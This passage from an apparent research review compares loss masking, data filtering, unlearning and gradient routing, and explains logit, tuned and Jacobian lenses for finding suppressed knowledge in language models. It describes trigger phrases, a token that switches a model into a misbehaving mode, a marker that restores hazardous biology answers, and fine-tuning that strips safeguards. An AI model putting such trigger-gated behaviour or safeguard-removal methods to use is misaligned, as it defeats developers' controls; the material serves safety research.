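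Zero exact copies in 100 samples is a less strict result than it sounds. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%. An exact copy also requires 48 correct tokens in a row. If the model chose each of them with a probability of 0.9, it would complete the signature in only 0.6% of samples, although it would then know the text very well. A more sensitive measure is exposure, which Schwarzschild and colleagues use for four-digit codes. They score all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them and find the rank r of the true one:

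exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

A true code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. The measure can therefore detect partial learning even if the model never produces the code. The same method would work for the phone number in a masked signature.

In another experiment, Kosireddy and Lucas tested whether a model could respond to a masked phrase without producing it unprompted. They inserted three unrelated words, "milk represent particular", into 100 emails and ended each email with a notice that began with "WATERMARK". A company could use such a trigger to prove that a model belongs to it, but only if the model doesn't reveal the trigger unprompted. With the trigger masked, the model never produced it in 100 samples from an empty prompt, compared with 6% without masking. When the prompt contained the trigger, the model produced the notice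 in 89% of samples with masking and 75% without. After a single pass over the data, it produced the notice in 33% of samples with masking and 14% without.

So the masked phrase worked as context at least as well as the unmasked one. Kosireddy and Lucas warn that its apparent advantage may come from their settings and small samples. The experiment is still the clearest case of a split between the roles, because the model responds to a phrase it was not trained to write.

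In these experiments, the researchers already knew which tokens to mask. Developers who want to keep private data out of a model often don't know this, so *Surprise Masking* (2026) uses the token-level loss to choose which passages to mask. Any automatic method will miss some passages, and each unmasked copy trains the model to produce the text.

### A new token as context only

A token that developers add to a model's vocabulary has never been a training target before. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added such a token to Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, to mark a special mode in which an AI may misbehave. They first trained the base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents covered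 dangerous advice, rogue behaviour such as deception, and help for malicious users in equal parts. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, each with a system prompt (the developer's opening instruction) that named the mode. They hoped the model would connect the bad advice with the token and behave well without it.

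In the main version, O'Brien and colleagues masked the loss wherever the new token was the target. In an appendix, they compare this with an unmasked version trained with the same data, tokeniser and settings at every stage. The two versions behaved equally well before training on the risky advice. Afterwards, without the token in the system prompt, the masked model gave clearly fewer harmful answers and kept slightly more of its general abilities. Both models learned harmless properties of the training data, such as answering in German, about equally well.

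The comparison shows that the loss on a single token can change behaviour far from that token. It doesn't show whether the masked model can write the token, because O'Brien and colleagues measured harmful answers, not the token's probability. They don't establish the mechanism, but an unmasked model may learn to predict the token from its surroundings, so that a risky question alone moves the hidden state towards the special mode. Masking would remove the training pressure to learn that prediction. Measuring the token's probability after ordinary risky questions would be a first test of this idea.

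The model could still behave harmfully. When O'Brien and colleagues put the token back into the system prompt, harmful answers rose to about the level of a model without the special documents. Related words had part of this effect. The model gave harmful answers to 21% of questions about risky advice with a plain system prompt, 51% when the prompt mentioned a "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, and 43% when it mentioned a "simulation mode". None of these prompts had led to harmful advice before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

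### Answers that depend on a marker

Token Inoculation is designed to make a model depend on a marker. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special token before hazardous sentences in a corpus of biology texts and continued training several chat models on it. They then fine-tuned each model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker directly before each correct answer. The fine-tuning data also paired some of the same questions with a refusal and no marker (500 for most models and 2,000 for Phi-4 in the main comparison). The loss excluded only the marker, so the models were fully trained to produce the hazardous answers. SLUNG avoids such training.

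The table gives the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons:

| Model | Before this training | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 80.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 9.9% |

Without the marker, Qwen refused 86.3% of the questions. The marker restores the answers when the company's own software puts it at the start of the reply, but a user who types it into the question still gets refusals.

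This is diversion that the developers built themselves, and a brief analysis of the model's internals supports that reading. Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 45 of 48 in Qwen, with and without the marker. The marker lowered the logit of "Sorry" by 5.5, which cuts its odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 245, and raised the logit of "virus" by 2.5. When they left the marker out of the biology texts and used it only in fine-tuning, it still lowered the logits of refusal words but no longer raised those of biological words. The switch away from refusal and the link to the subject therefore came from different stages of training.

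Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned to predict the answers it should refuse. This seems to go against SLUNG. A model trained on refusals alone refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, while the model with Token Inoculation refused 33. They also varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge under the marker tended to be better at separating hazardous questions from harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

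This is good evidence that knowing a subject helps a model refuse selectively. It is weaker evidence that the model must learn to write the answers, because no comparison model read the same answers as masked context. Adding one that did would test SLUNG's premise directly.

Two models can give similar outputs even if one of them can answer many more questions when given the marker. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave two models extra refusal training against attempts to get around their safeguards. Without the marker, the model with Token Inoculation then answered 1.3% of hazardous questions correctly, and the model trained on refusals alone answered 0.6%. Adding the marker raised the first model's score to 43.6%, while the second model scored 0.5%. The second model may still know the answers too. Its low score with the marker doesn't rule this out, because its training never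 connected the marker with them.

### Users' messages in chat training

Chatbot developers also use masking routinely. Kosireddy and Lucas trace their method to a remark in the paper on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model. Llama 2's developers removed the loss on users' questions so that the model would learn to answer them without learning to write them. Developers of agents apply the same rule to other inserted text. An agent's record mixes the model's own words with search results and the output of other programs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends computing the loss only on tokens the model produced. Otherwise, training would treat a search engine's output as the model's own choice.

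A chat model therefore reads many user messages at this stage without being trained to write them. The base model learned how people ask questions from forums, letters and interviews. Chat training puts no direct pressure on that ability, because no permitted words compete inside a user's message. Masking should not make chat models very bad at writing as users, as it would if it always suppressed text. The ability may still drift in either direction, as the completion of input-only names did in the experiment by Szep and colleagues.

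This ability stays hidden in normal use simply because a chat model learns to end its reply with a marker, and the program running it then stops and waits for the user. The absence of invented user messages shows that the model has learned where to stop, but it gives little evidence of what the model would write if the program let it continue.

Researchers who need simulated users to test chatbots have to know whether a chat model lacks the ability to write like a user or has it but doesn't show it. If they ask the model to play a customer, the text still appears in the assistant's turn, where training has rewarded helpful and complete answers. An unconvincing customer may reflect the habits of that role. A better test is to give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and measure the perplexity of real user messages under both the chat model and its base model. Similar values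 would mean that masked training had left the ability in place.

### Measurements still missing

Wang and colleagues report no lens, steering or relearning experiments for their SLUNG models, and Kosireddy and Lucas leave tests of what their masked model still holds internally to future work. For the names in TOFU, a lens could show whether a name's probability rises in the middle layers and falls again before the output. Such a rise and fall seems quite likely, because OLMo 1B could copy names before fine-tuning. Patching could provide further evidence, for example by copying the state before a name from the original model into the masked one. For the signature, the account above predicts no such trace, because the model never learned what comes after the first line.

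Relearning should separate the two cases most clearly. If the masked model only avoids beginning a name, fine-tuning on a few answers with ordinary names should also bring back the invented names, including those of authors who don't occur in the new data. But if the model never learned a phone number, it would need to be trained on that number, with about as many repetitions as a model that had never seen the emails.

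All of these experiments also began with a trained model. Wang and colleagues could not afford to train one from scratch with SLUNG and leave that to future work. Such a model would have no earlier training in writing the high-risk text, so any ability it showed to write it would have to come from reading that text, from other material, or from passages the classifier missed.

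## Comparison with models that never learned the material

Quick recovery after a little fine-tuning is weak evidence that a masked or unlearned model had kept an ability, because a model that already knows English picks up many new subjects quickly. A probe that separates medical sentences from others is also weak evidence, because the two kinds of sentence contain different words. Showing that an ability is blocked rather than missing requires a comparison model that never learned the material but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the masked or unlearned model recovers much faster than the comparison model, it has probably kept something from the material. If both recover at the same pace, there is no reason to assume a block.

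*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes models that lack the internal mechanisms for a task from models that merely perform it badly. It treats retraining from scratch without the unwanted data as the gold standard of unlearning.

Leaving documents out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model never learns the material. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering individual tokens. One of their methods applies a loss mask from the start of training, so their work comes close to the experiment that Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to run.

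### Medicine masked, replaced or removed

Rathi and Radford trained transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tried to keep the models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the text on both sides of it. One method masked the loss on medical tokens. A second, replacement, also swapped each medical token for a "hidden" symbol, so the model could not read it. A third, document filtering, used a separate classifier to select whole documents for removal. In the terms of Yuan and colleagues, replacement removes medical tokens from both the target stream and the context stream.

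Document filtering leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. The document-filtered model therefore still learned to predict many medical words from the remaining documents. The replacement model is the closest to one that never trained on the material, though its token classifier misclassified about 11% of tokens in tests.

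To express the damage in units of training, Rathi and Radford looked up how little compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical articles equally badly:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, reaching more than 7000-fold with replacement and about 30-fold with document filtering for the largest models. These ratios correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. For example, if loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a 7000-fold slowdown would mean a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown a 19% higher loss.

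Loss is also a biased measure for a masked model, because the mask acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed, and token filtering lowered biology scores slightly.

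The exam results help show whether the masked model's output is merely blocked, because each answer is a single letter. A readout that only kept medical words from appearing would not stop a model from choosing "B". The masked model still failed, so blocked medical words alone cannot explain its failure.

The masked model's free answers give the same impression. When asked how adults get botulism, it gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. It could copy the word "botulism" from the question, but it had not learned what the word meant. This is the reverse of the Roshni Rahman example, because Rathi and Radford had masked the medical facts along with the medical terms.

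### Catching up by fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed until it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did before fine-tuning. They included a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's hidden states on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the masked model 3 times as many, and the replacement model 13 times as many.

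The RMU model started with a loss about three times as high as the replacement model's, but its loss fell steeply within a few steps, while the losses of the filtered models fell gradually. A very bad initial score is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is gone.

The masked model needed three times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model, and twice as many as the document-filtered model. If it had learned to write medical text but could not output it, it should have caught up about as fast as the RMU model. It therefore probably lacked most of what it needed to generate medical text.

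The replacement model needed more than four times as many tokens as the masked model (13/3 ≈ 4.3), although neither had learned to predict the medical tokens. The masked model had read them, which apparently gave fine-tuning something to build on. Rathi and Radford had expected that masking might let a model form useful representations of medical words from their context. A model that reads "insulin" and "diabetes" many times can learn which ordinary words tend to follow them. Fine-tuning then only has to connect these representations to the output, which should take less data than forming them as well.

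Part of the gap may arise because the replacement model was trained on sentences full of hidden symbols and had to adapt to complete medical sentences during fine-tuning. Its higher initial loss could also lengthen the catch-up. Replacing the same number of words from another subject would show how much replacement alone slows the learning of medicine. Without such a control, the factor of four is best read as an upper estimate of what reading contributed.

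### Recognising medicine without knowing it

Rathi and Radford also fitted linear probes to the models' hidden states. Probes that labeled tokens as medical or non-medical did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as model size increased. On the harder task of distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in medical preprints, probes did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered model. The document-filtered models did not show this drop, presumably because they had still learned from scattered medical passages.

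Only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters, were given the harder test. Token-filtered models of this size were also the weakest at recognising medicine in general, so larger ones could have less difficulty with subfields.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the models mainly learn to separate tokens they were trained on from tokens they were not. A word's unfamiliarity is enough to identify it as medical, but not to identify its field of medicine. This explanation fits the replacement model better than the masked one, which had medical words in its input throughout training. The masked model may struggle to distinguish medical fields because of which words kept their loss. Phrases such as "the results suggest" follow text on both neurology and infectious disease, so training on them does little to teach the model the difference.

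A preprint's words usually reveal its field, so the token-filtered models had this information in their input, but a linear probe could not read it from their activations.

The coarse distinction was enough to control behaviour. Rathi and Radford trained the largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The replacement model refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

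This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who argued from their Token Inoculation experiments that knowledge of a subject helps a model refuse precisely. But their models had to separate hazardous from harmless questions within virology, which a model cannot do just by detecting that a question is unfamiliar.

### Why masking looked better in SLUNG

In the toxicity test by Wang and colleagues, probes worked better on masked models than on normally trained ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, probes on masked models were slightly worse for medicine in general and much worse for its subfields. The experiments differ in several ways, so these results conflict less than they first appear to.

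In SLUNG, training on the masked posts only adjusted the representations of an almost finished model, whereas Rathi and Radford's models formed all their representations with the mask in place. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, delaying masking until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective by the compute measure.

The vocabulary differed too. Insults mostly use everyday words, but a word such as "catheter" occurs mainly in medical text, so a token filter removes most of its appearances as a target and leaves the model few chances to learn from predicting it.

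Wang and colleagues masked less than 3% of their training tokens. For medicine, the share was probably closer to 10%, since the document classifier flagged 18% of documents and about half of the tokens in them were medical. Masking long technical passages also leaves the model fewer ordinary words nearby to predict, and predicting those words could teach it about the passage.

How fine a distinction the test requires probably matters most. The masked models did well at separating toxic from harmless text and medical from non-medical text, but both distinctions are coarse. The SLUNG experiments did not test a finer one, comparable to neurology versus infectious disease. Probing the SLUNG models for the difference between, say, threats and insults based on religion would do so. If the masked models lost their advantage there, the two sets of results would be consistent. Running the subfield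 test on Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models would be equally useful, because it would show whether the weakness is specific to very small models.

### Missing facts and intact reading

Rathi and Radford's largest models were still small. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words related to dangerous biology, about 8% of documents in the main training phase. They tested the models on one version of WMDP-Bio in which a model must recognise the right answer as a continuation of the question, without seeing a list of options. The filtered models scored at chance on this version and showed no measurable loss in other abilities.

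The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The safeguards the team had added to finished models withstood less than a tenth as much. One of these, Circuit Breaking, trains a model to scramble its hidden states when the unwanted subject comes up.

Fine-tuning on harmless text distinguishes missing knowledge from blocked output more clearly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on that subject did not change. Since the articles could hardly have taught a model the subject, the recovered answers must have come from knowledge that the Circuit Breaking model still had and the filtered models lacked.

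The team also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, which means they could use new information about a subject that the filter had largely kept out of their training. The questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract, so the test shows that the models could find and apply a stated fact, but not that they could reason like biologists.

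This result also weakens one argument for masking. A model doesn't always have to read about a subject during training to use a passage about it later, because much of the skill of reading carries over from other subjects. Masked training can add familiarity with the subject's terms and how they relate. Giving the same open-book questions to a masked model and a filtered one could measure how much that familiarity helps.

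When O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breaking to the filtered models, the models still failed when given the abstract. So a model can lack the facts and also be blocked from using them when someone supplies them. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstract.

Filtering doesn't produce a useful comparison model for every kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could also elicit such behaviour. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which occur in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need little special knowledge. A model that has never read toxic posts may already be able to write them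 because insults require little beyond ordinary English. Its recovery after fine-tuning would therefore be a misleading baseline for a model that lacks the ability.

### Confining a capability to chosen parameters

A filtered model needs its own training run, so it may differ from the original in many ways besides the missing material. Gradient routing allows a closer comparison. The model learns the material in a known part of the network, and the developers then delete that part.

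Cloud and colleagues multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. The loss and the forward computation stay the same, but each example can change only the parameters its mask allows. Unlike loss masking, this still trains the model to produce the material.

In a small demonstration, the researchers let training to predict the token "California" update a group of middle layers only through the first entry of the hidden state. After training, the output rows for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also pointed strongly along this entry, though the researchers had not routed those tokens. They call this effect absorption. Once part of the network is useful for some examples, the network uses it for related ones too, so there is less need to learn the same thing elsewhere. The method can therefore catch material that the labels miss, which a data filter cannot do.

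The team also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to chosen units in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these units initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). The team repaired the model with 32 steps of general training and then retrained it on two virology documents. After this, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words, the rise on virology text was still 0.17, so the deletion had evidently affected more than the probabilities of those words.

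In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only these parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the team switched the biology parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the team set the biology parameters to zero.

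Deleting parts of a network can make certain words extremely improbable everywhere, which would produce a high loss even if the knowledge survived. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues trained one correction for each vocabulary token and added it to that token's logit in every context. After the correction, the biology loss was still higher than in the filtered models, and the increase was spread over many tokens. A constant disadvantage for some words therefore cannot explain the result, though the correction could not have repaired a block that depends on context.

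Fine-tuning supported the same conclusion. The model with deleted parameters needed 92 million biology tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The model with deleted parameters improved faster at first than a filtered model of similar general ability, then at about the same pace. Shilov and colleagues conclude that some of the biology was easy to recover but most of it was not.

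Even before the deletion, this model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, which limits its use as a before-and-after comparison. Part of what looks like successful removal was poor learning. A version with looser masks learned biology better. Before the deletion, it matched an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute, and afterward it matched one trained with 12%.

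Shilov and colleagues also measured partial learning. They trained a series of ordinary models on English children's stories with increasing amounts of Spanish, and used the results to draw a curve of Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. They then trained a model with Selective Gradient Masking on data where the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the exposure had leaked into the rest of the network. The same kind of curve could show how many normally trained medical tokens would teach a model as much as a million masked ones. That would be more informative than a single comparison model, because masking may well leave a model between full knowledge and none.

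### Slower than a model that never learned

A model can take far longer to learn material than one that never trained on it, so the never-trained model does not mark the slow end of a scale from blocked to missing ability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on text without medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary steps, took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. A model trained this way with 1.03 billion parameters needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

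Neither model had received the normal training in medicine. The extra training steps had apparently left the weights in a state from which medicine is harder to learn. Slow relearning alone therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing, because a model's earlier training can also make it slow to relearn.

The table gives the fine-tuning needed to catch up in each study, relative to document filtering. From left to right, the columns show the results of Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi.

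| Treatment | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Biology, 254 million parameters | Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMU | 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.5 (on a filtered model) |
| Loss masking | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Replacement | 8.7 | not tested | 2.2 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | not tested | 1.1 | not tested |
| Filtering with steps that raise the loss | not tested | not tested | 20 |

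The ratio for replacement differs fourfold between the two medical studies, which used different model sizes, optimisers and filtering rates, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact ratios.

In the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model after training on only 100,000 PubMed tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The unfiltered model had trained on about 4 billion tokens from the documents that the filter removed. 100,000 tokens cannot replace all that knowledge, so the improvement probably came largely from learning how PubMed articles are written. The unfiltered model had not been trained on that style, because its medical text came from web pages. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of comparison, and their ratios may partly reflect the same effect. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same articles and then comparing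 exam answers would be a fairer test of whether the filtered models had caught up in medicine.

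## What lenses show in the intermediate layers

The speed of relearning indicates how much of a subject a model kept, but not where in the network its computation stops. A lens is more direct, because a researcher can use it to look for a suppressed name in each layer. If the name ranks high in some layer and low in the output, the model has probably computed it. If it never ranks high, the result is much harder to interpret.

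### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). To use it at layer ℓ, a researcher takes the hidden state h_ℓ at one position, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W and applies the softmax:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

The most probable tokens are the reading for that layer. At the last layer, p_ℓ is simply the model's output.

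The final state is h_ℓ plus the updates from the remaining layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero and shows what the model would output if it stopped after layer ℓ. This output could be nonsense, because a model could rotate its vectors after every layer and still compute the same answers. In practice, residual connections tend to keep the layers in similar coordinates. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist mostly found nonsense or rough guesses in the early layers and good guesses well before the final layer.

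After the words "model with 175", for example, "million" ranked first in earlier layers of GPT-2, but the model's final prediction was a comma. No training had suppressed "million"; the later layers simply changed the prediction. A word can therefore rank high in earlier layers and then drop in a normal model. This pattern is evidence of a block only if it is missing or weaker in the same model before the suppressing training.

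In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. If OLMo 1B copies names in the same way, a masked name might become visible for only a layer or two before the suppression sets in. If the same layers retrieve the name and suppress it, it might never become visible. In either case, the lack of a peak in the middle layers would not show that masking had destroyed the ability to copy.

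### Lenses that correct for changing coordinates

The logit lens works badly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured how much the lens's average token probabilities differed from those of the model's final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Someone reading the state at a name's own position could easily mistake the repeated name for a prediction.

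Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned affine map, which consists of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues fit the map on ordinary text so that p_ℓ comes as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens predicted that output much better than the logit lens did. This fitting also doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't express. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) warns that a lens fitted to the true answers instead of the model's output may bring out mechanisms that the model does not use.

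When a word is suppressed, however, the final output is a poor training target for a tuned lens, because the word is missing there. A lens fitted to the suppressed model could learn to reproduce the suppression. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. On prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of those steps.

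They developed the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a hidden state affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t′ ≥ t

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In one test, the team told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook", "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, "edly" replaced it, and the model continued the sentence correctly. The model was holding "orange" in its state while it wrote something else. The word was neither a revised guess nor one that training had suppressed.

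The same study shows that a model can use a concept that does not appear in the lens. When the team asked for the next word of a passage, the model chose an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked for the word's part of speech. The model had used the grammatical category both times. Sparse combinations of the lens's word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's state.

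Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, have a model put the state into words. They run the model on a source prompt, copy one hidden state and insert it into a run on a different prompt:

h*_(i*,ℓ*) ← f(h_(i,ℓ))

The asterisks mark the position, layer and hidden state in the second run. The function f can leave the state unchanged or map it into the coordinates of another model. One prompt lists several words, each written twice in a row, and ends with a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder, so the model tends to name whatever the state represents. From layer 10 onwards, this method predicted the final output better than the logit lens or a version of the tuned lens in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters.

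Other prompts ask the model to describe the inserted state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used states from the last token of "Alexander the Great". States from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The researchers note that the layers after the insertion can add information. A correct description shows that these layers can recover the content from the state, but the state may not have contained all of it. According to *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), the result also depends heavily on the choice of model, prompt and position.

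### Reading through an altered matrix

The logit lens uses the model's own readout, which is a further weakness when training may have changed that readout. At layer ℓ, the logit of a name is u_name · norm(h_ℓ), where u_name is the name's row in W. If training adds a vector d to this row and leaves the hidden states alone, the name's logit changes by d · norm(h_ℓ) at every layer. A damaged row can therefore make the name rank low throughout the network, which is also what we would expect if no hidden state carried the name.

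A high rank in a middle layer is still informative, because the name has come through despite any damage to its row.

How much this matters depends on the token. The rows of common word pieces, such as those in an invented author's name, should remain usable, but the logit lens is close to useless for a special token masked everywhere.

If the model before suppression is still available, the researcher can read the new hidden states with both the current normalisation and unembedding matrix and the original ones. A name that ranks high only with the original matrix suggests a damaged readout. This comparison works only if training has not moved the hidden states into different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues tested something similar with Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA, by combining the affine maps fitted to LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general text, this combination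 matched Vicuna's output less closely than a lens fitted to Vicuna, but by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On chat data, there was no significant difference. Ordinary chat training therefore seems to preserve the coordinates fairly well, but the unlearning method RMU may not, because it deliberately disrupts hidden states.

Patchscopes can avoid the altered matrix by inserting the suppressed model's state into the original model. But if the state still represents a description such as "the author of this book", the original model may supply the author's name from its own weights. A control would insert states from a comparison model that never learned the name. If the original model outputs the name then too, its output is weak evidence that the suppressed model retains it.

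| Lens | What it applies before the readout | Does it use the altered matrix? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Yes, unless the researcher substitutes the original | Misses information in other coordinates |
| Tuned lens | A map fitted to the final output | Yes, unless the researcher uses the original model's map and matrix | May reproduce the suppression |
| Jacobian lens | The average effect of a state on the final layer | Yes, with the same exception | May miss content that later layers usually remove |
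| Patchscopes in the same model | The model's own later layers | Yes, but the model can describe the content in other words | Later layers can add content or suppress it |
| Patchscopes in the original model | The original's later layers | No | The original can add its own knowledge |

The entry for the Jacobian lens follows from its formula. If a late layer regularly cancels the direction of a name, the derivative includes the cancellation and the lens tends to miss the name. If a late layer instead adds a fixed offset against the name, the derivative of that offset is zero, so it doesn't affect the lens, which can still show the name. The Jacobian lens might therefore be useful for detecting such an offset, though the study by Gurnee and colleagues did not set out to test this.

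None of these entries establishes whether a model uses what the lens finds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of the logit lens and pairs logit lens readings with interventions on the same hidden states.

### Answers that later layers overwrite

The best-known early finding on misleading prompts comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models up to 40 labelled examples before a question. In some prompts, all the labels were consistently wrong. For example, every positive sentence might be labelled "negative". The tests covered 14 text classification datasets and 11 models.

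In the early layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of the model after layer 16:

| GPT-J | Accuracy after wrong examples | Accuracy after correct examples |
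|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without late feed-forward networks | 38.0% | 65.8% |

This is diversion, because the model was forming a better answer until late attention heads replaced it with a label copied from the examples. But the late layers explain only part of the damage. Removing them closed 10 points of the 28-point accuracy gap between wrong and correct examples, so the false labels had already affected the model's internal state by layer 16. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

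*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) used the finding to build a safeguard against harmful context. On most of its datasets, stopping the computation early improved answers after such context, and with some settings it did not significantly worsen answers after helpful context.

If a masked name appears as late as "plasma" did, though, early stopping would be a poor way to recover it. Applying a lens to the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward networks as well could show which of them adds the name and which removes it. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) proposes a single lens design for all these components.

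### The right concept without the right word

A model may also find the right concept but fail to express it in the required language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They applied the logit lens to the last ten layers and counted a word as solved if any layer before the output gave a correct translation in any language other than the source. For example, if a model was asked to translate the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi, the English word in an intermediate layer would count.

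They then calculated the share of failures that arose after this point:

translation loss = (words solved in an earlier layer − words correct in the output) / words wrong in the output

The loss is the share of a model's wrong outputs for which it had found the right word internally. If a model solves 80 of 100 words internally but gets only 40 right in the output, the loss is 40 of 60 errors, or 67%. The loss was above one half for 65% of language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama 3.1. It reached 91% for translation from Spanish to Marathi in Llama 3.1.

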